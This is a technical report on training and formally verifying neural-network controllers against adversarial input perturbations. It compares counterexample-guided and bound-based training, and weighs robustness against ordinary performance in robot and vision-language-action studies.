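Researchers call this kind of training counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Early versions for neural networks used exact solvers to find counterexamples. As Yang and colleagues recount, Chang and colleagues used a general-purpose logic solver in 2019 but had difficulty with systems of more than two state variables. In 2021, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, which scaled better but required them to approximate the machine's equations with linear pieces.

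A third method, from 2023, worked on a system with four state variables, a pole balanced on a cart. Its developers also reported a proof for a simulated aircraft with six, but Yang and colleagues found an error in the code. The program was meant to exclude only states very close to the target, but it compared the smallest deviation with the threshold instead of the largest. It therefore excluded far more states, which the proof did not cover. After the correction, training no longer succeeded.

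Yang and colleagues replaced the solvers with PGD during training and ran α,β-CROWN only afterwards. They also relaxed the condition. Earlier methods had required V to fall throughout the box, including at states that the final guarantee would not cover. In the vehicle example, a box from −5 to 5 would fail that test because V rises beyond 3, even though the region inside is sound. Yang and colleagues required, for every state x in the box, that

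V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in the box

For a simulated quadrotor with six state variables, PGD always found violations of the older condition, and the controllers were impossible to verify. With the new condition, α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 1.1 hours for the quadrotor and 33 seconds for a pendulum.

Yang and colleagues attribute this result to combining PGD attacks, which need little compute, with ℓ₁ regularisation. They used the regularisation to make verification easier, as Xiao and colleagues had done for image classifiers.

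In a harder test, the quadrotor had to estimate its state from a lidar, which measures distances with lasers. The proof took 8.9 hours. It covers errors in the initial state estimate but not continuing sensor noise, and the proved region fills only about 1/150,000 of the box. MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) lists disturbances such as wind gusts as future work. Junnarkar and colleagues have since covered disturbances, though only for a pendulum.

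CEGIS also depends on good initialization. Li, Zhong and colleagues found in 2025 that without it, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them, and training fails. Their two-stage method first learns a nearly working controller from simulated runs, then uses PGD to find counterexamples. It estimated regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times larger than those from earlier methods, and Junnarkar and colleagues took their expanding box from it.

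Some recent work omits the final proof. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) use PGD to train controllers for machines whose physics changes over time, such as a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. They stop training when the violation rate in the search falls below 1% and the region has stopped growing, and they evaluate the region empirically. The controller may work well, but the remaining violations could include states from which the machine never recovers, so these regions are not comparable with proved ones.

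### Training on bounds instead of counterexamples

Removing counterexamples one by one does not tighten the verifier's bounds, just as PGD training does not tighten them for image classifiers. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues report that certified training can produce a 2D quadrotor model that is five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. They don't give the verification times behind this figure.

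Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, report larger gains from the method. They divide the whole box of states into smaller boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each, and train the networks to lower these bounds. After each pass, they split every box in which they still cannot rule out a violation. For the quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million, and 95.6% of them were provably free of violations when training ended. A PGD term remains in the loss with a weight of only 0.0001, mainly to remove obvious violations early.

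The table compares this method with that of Yang and colleagues, using controllers of the same size.

| Quadrotor | Training on | Training time | Verification time | Volume proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State known | Counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 3.29 |
| | Bounds | 1.5 h | 49 s | 54.39 |
| Lidar | Counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 0.0000000067 |
| | Bounds | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 0.0000011 |

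With a known state, verification was 80 times faster and the proved region was 16 times larger. With lidar, verification was 11 times faster and the region was 164 times larger. But some of the work had moved into training, and with a known state the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. The verifier also started from the boxes that training had split. Without them, it took 144 seconds with a known state and had not finished after 12 hours with lidar.

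The region's volume also grows much more than its extent in each direction, because volume multiplies over all the state variables. A region 16 times larger in six dimensions extends about 1.6 times as far in each direction, and one 164 times larger in eight dimensions extends about 1.9 times as far. The two methods also use different terms to make the region grow, so the gain may not come entirely from training on bounds.

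With either kind of training, the number of state variables remains the main obstacle. After training, α,β-CROWN examined only 12 boxes for the easiest pendulum that Shi and colleagues tested, which has two state variables. It examined 154 million for the quadrotor with six variables and 2.7 billion for the lidar version with eight.

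## What adversarial training costs robots in ordinary operation

Robots mostly receive ordinary sensor readings, so making a controller resist the worst input errors isn't worthwhile if it then does its normal job much worse. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested this tradeoff on a real robot in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* and concluded that the loss in ordinary performance was too large. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report much smaller losses, and sometimes none, though few of them test PGD on its own.

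### A robot that follows its operator

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a lidar. An operator switches it on and off with gestures, and while it is on, it follows the operator from about a metre away. One network sorts camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle". Another turns 541 lidar distances into one of seven movement commands.

Lechner and colleagues trained the gesture network with the single-step attack FGSM, which could change each colour value by up to one or two levels out of 255. They counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven scenarios, such as direct sunlight or an operator in a surgical mask.

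| Training radius | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked training images | Misread gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 98.4% | No attack | 2 |
| 1 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

At radius 2, the network lost a lot of accuracy and gained hardly any robustness, which looks more like failed training than a trade of one for the other. About 45% of the images belong to the "idle" class, so a network that always output "idle" would score about 45% under any attack, above this network's 32.5%. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of an existing image network, which may have limited how robust it could become.

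The lidar network was trained with a certified method that uses interval bounds, so its results are not evidence about PGD. The network was required never to drive the robot forward when an object is within 20 centimetres. At level 1, this rule applies only when at least three neighbouring distances are that short. At level 2, one is enough. Level 3 also allows the other distances to range up to 4 metres instead of 3.

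| Safety requirement | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attack could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The certified networks were immune to such attacks but followed the operator less well. The level 3 network's accuracy on the training data was 57.3%, probably because it had stopped driving forward altogether. Three of the seven commands go forward, and all seven are about equally common in the data, so a network that never chose those three and got everything else right would score about 57%.

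### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues argue that average accuracy hides how errors are distributed, and they define three patterns:

- A transient error is a wrong output at one input, with correct outputs all around it. One misread camera frame is an example.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers slightly too far left.
- A conditional error affects one region of inputs, where the average loss exceeds a threshold, while the average elsewhere stays below it.

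The gesture network's mistakes were spread across the scenarios, and the researchers interpret them as transient errors. The level 1 and level 2 followers failed only while moving forward, close to the situations the safety rule covers, so their errors were conditional. Conditional errors can do more harm in a control loop because the robot may stay in the affected region and repeat the mistake at every step.

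A theorem in the same paper states that this kind of training leaves a larger expected error outside the protected regions than inside them. But the proof assumes that the worst loss inside is below the average loss on the training data, which is close to assuming the result. The theorem also compares two regions for the same network rather than a robust network with an ordinary one. The case against adversarial training therefore depends on the robot tests, which appear to use one network per setting.

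### What "an order of magnitude" refers to

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) checked whether newer techniques had improved this tradeoff. They tested 456 models, including larger networks, networks with smoother activation functions, and vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Some models also used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The attack was iterative FGSM, which takes k steps of size ε/k from the recorded image. It is similar to PGD without a random start, but needs no projection because the steps cannot add up to more than ε.

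In one task, networks trained on summer and winter drives steered a simulated car using camera images. Their adversarial training radii ranged from 0 to 8 colour steps. Each model drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Most models with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At the larger radii no model drove safely, and adversarial training made the autumn results much worse. The drives included no attacks, so the test shows how adversarial training affects ordinary driving but not how well it protects against attacks.

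The gesture task measured both. The table gives averages over five training runs, with attacks of up to 8 colour steps.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new images | Accuracy under attack, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million weights) | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| | ε = 2 | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| | ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| Small vision transformer (22 million) | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
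| Large vision transformer (304 million) | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| | ε = 2 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| | ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| | ε = 8 with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss in ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improved robustness "by an order of magnitude". Their introduction explains that this compares the loss from adversarial training with the single-digit improvements from the newer techniques, not with the robustness gained from adversarial training itself. That gain was large. At ε = 4, ResNet50 lost 25 points of clean accuracy and gained 75 points under attack.

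The ratio is not always ten, even in the researchers' own comparison. On the lidar task, a network 16 times larger scored 2.2 points higher at safety level 2, while the safety requirement lowered that larger network's score by 6.7 points, about three times that gain. The stronger argument is that no certified lidar follower reached a validation accuracy above 80%, the level the researchers estimate from earlier robot tests that it needs to work acceptably.

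The large vision transformer with AWP is an important exception. It was about as accurate as the same network with ordinary training and far more robust. Compared with the most accurate ordinary network, it lost 5 points of accuracy and gained 89 points of robustness. Lechner and colleagues suggested that combining several techniques might eventually close the gap.

### Smaller losses in 2025 and 2026

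Both studies are mostly of historical interest, because many robot policies now start from large pretrained networks. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movement commands. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, π0, using PGD to perturb the images within a radius of 8/255 and the recorded commands within a radius of 0.03. They also trained on corrupted images and reworded instructions, with an algorithm that repeatedly chose whichever corruption did the most harm.

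In simulation, the success rate without disturbances fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%, while the average under 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from PGD. Training with only the PGD attack on commands raised the average to 64.8%. The rest of the gain depends on the input training, which mixes PGD with corruptions similar to those in the test. On a real arm, the robust policy did far better than π0 under disturbances. Without disturbances, every method succeeded 100% of the time, so that test was too easy to reveal a small loss.

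*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models trained against adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead a robot when its camera sees them. Across three models and two groups of tasks, success without patches was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower after this training. Each difference could be chance, but all six are decreases, so the training probably does lower ordinary success slightly. Success under attack rose from 22.2% to 96.2% on one group of tasks and from 10.0% to 85.2% on a group of longer tasks. New patches designed against the retrained models reduced these rates to 85.4% and 43.8%, respectively. On a real arm, adversarial training raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 48.5%, but the paper does not report how often the retrained policy succeeded on the arm without patches.

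Robustness training can lower a robot's average success only slightly and still cause errors under particular conditions. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained a robot arm on images with randomly altered colours so that it would withstand coloured spotlights. In simulation, the policy became robust and ordinary success fell by at most 8 points. But when the real arm had to pick either a red or a blue ball, ordinary success was at most 48.8%, compared with 78.8% without the defence, because the policy had learned to ignore colour. A version that varied saturation and brightness but not hue reached 95.0%, and 88.8% under the spotlight. The training used random samples instead of a gradient search, but PGD has the same weakness wherever the correct command changes within the permitted range of inputs.

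Adversarial training can also improve ordinary operation. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a walking controller against a second network that learned to disturb its readings and commands. When the attacker disturbed every step, the controller became overcautious and performed worse in undisturbed simulation. Attacking only at vulnerable moments, such as the start of a staircase, avoided most of this loss. In trials without attacks, 20 per terrain, the real robot succeeded 90% of the time on slopes and 85% on stairs, compared with 55% and 45% for a controller trained on random disturbances. However, the attacker did not use PGD, and the real-robot tests did not include a controller trained without disturbances.

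Tests on real robots are still uncommon. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes a table of adversarial defences for robot control, most of which were tested in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

### From camera images to a handful of readings

Most of these robots use cameras, while the verified controllers in earlier sections take between two and eight numbers as input. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, so in a linear controller with weights of equal size, an attack on the image could move the output 32,768 times as far as an attack on the drone's six inputs. Real image networks are not linear and their weights are not equal, but a camera policy plausibly has to lose more of its sensitivity to become robust than a controller with few inputs does.

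Small controllers may therefore lose less. *ARMOR* (2025) trained a simulated drone's controller to withstand physical attacks on its sensors, and the controller performed as well as a PID controller when there was no attack. But a small loss is not guaranteed. The glider network's prediction error rose sharply, and some set-trained quadrotors flew more slowly.

The robot studies also cannot replace a proof because, apart from the certified lidar followers, they check robustness only against particular disturbances. They do test whole systems, including lighting, motors and the task itself, which few proofs cover.

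### When the less accurate controller is the better choice

Whether a loss of ordinary performance is worthwhile depends on how often the inputs are disturbed and how much harm a failure then causes. Suppose that a share p of a delivery drone's flights has disturbed readings. The robust controller has the lower expected cost if

p × (failures avoided on disturbed flights × cost of each) > (1 − p) × (extra failures on ordinary flights × cost of each)

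The numbers in this example are invented. The accurate controller fails on 2% of ordinary flights and 60% of disturbed ones, while the robust controller fails on 5% and 15%. A failure on an ordinary flight means a late parcel and costs €100. On a disturbed flight, it means a crash and costs €5,000.

| Disturbed flights | Accurate controller: expected cost per flight | Robust controller: expected cost per flight |
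|---|---|---|
| None | €2.00 | €5.00 |
| 1 in 10,000 | €2.30 | €5.07 |
| 1 in 500 | €8.00 | €6.49 |
| 1 in 100 | €31.98 | €12.45 |

The robust controller costs €3 more on each ordinary flight and saves €2,250 on each disturbed one, so it is the better choice when more than about 1 flight in 750 is disturbed. If every failure cost €100, the threshold would be 1 flight in 16.

By the same calculation, if all failures are equally harmful, the ResNet50 gesture network trained at ε = 4 would be worth using only if attacks affected more than about a quarter of its images. For the VLA model whose success rate in ordinary operation fell from 97.2% to 96.4%, the threshold is about 1 run in 80, even when calculated with its lower success rate against new patches.

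These thresholds apply only to disturbances as harmful as the ones in the tests. Ordinary sensor noise is usually much milder than a worst-case attack, as it was for the fuel estimator, so counting every noisy reading as an attack would overstate the benefit of robust training. For such cases, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, proposes training a network to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. With a deliberate attacker, p can depend on the choice of controller, because a drone that is easy to crash is a more attractive target.
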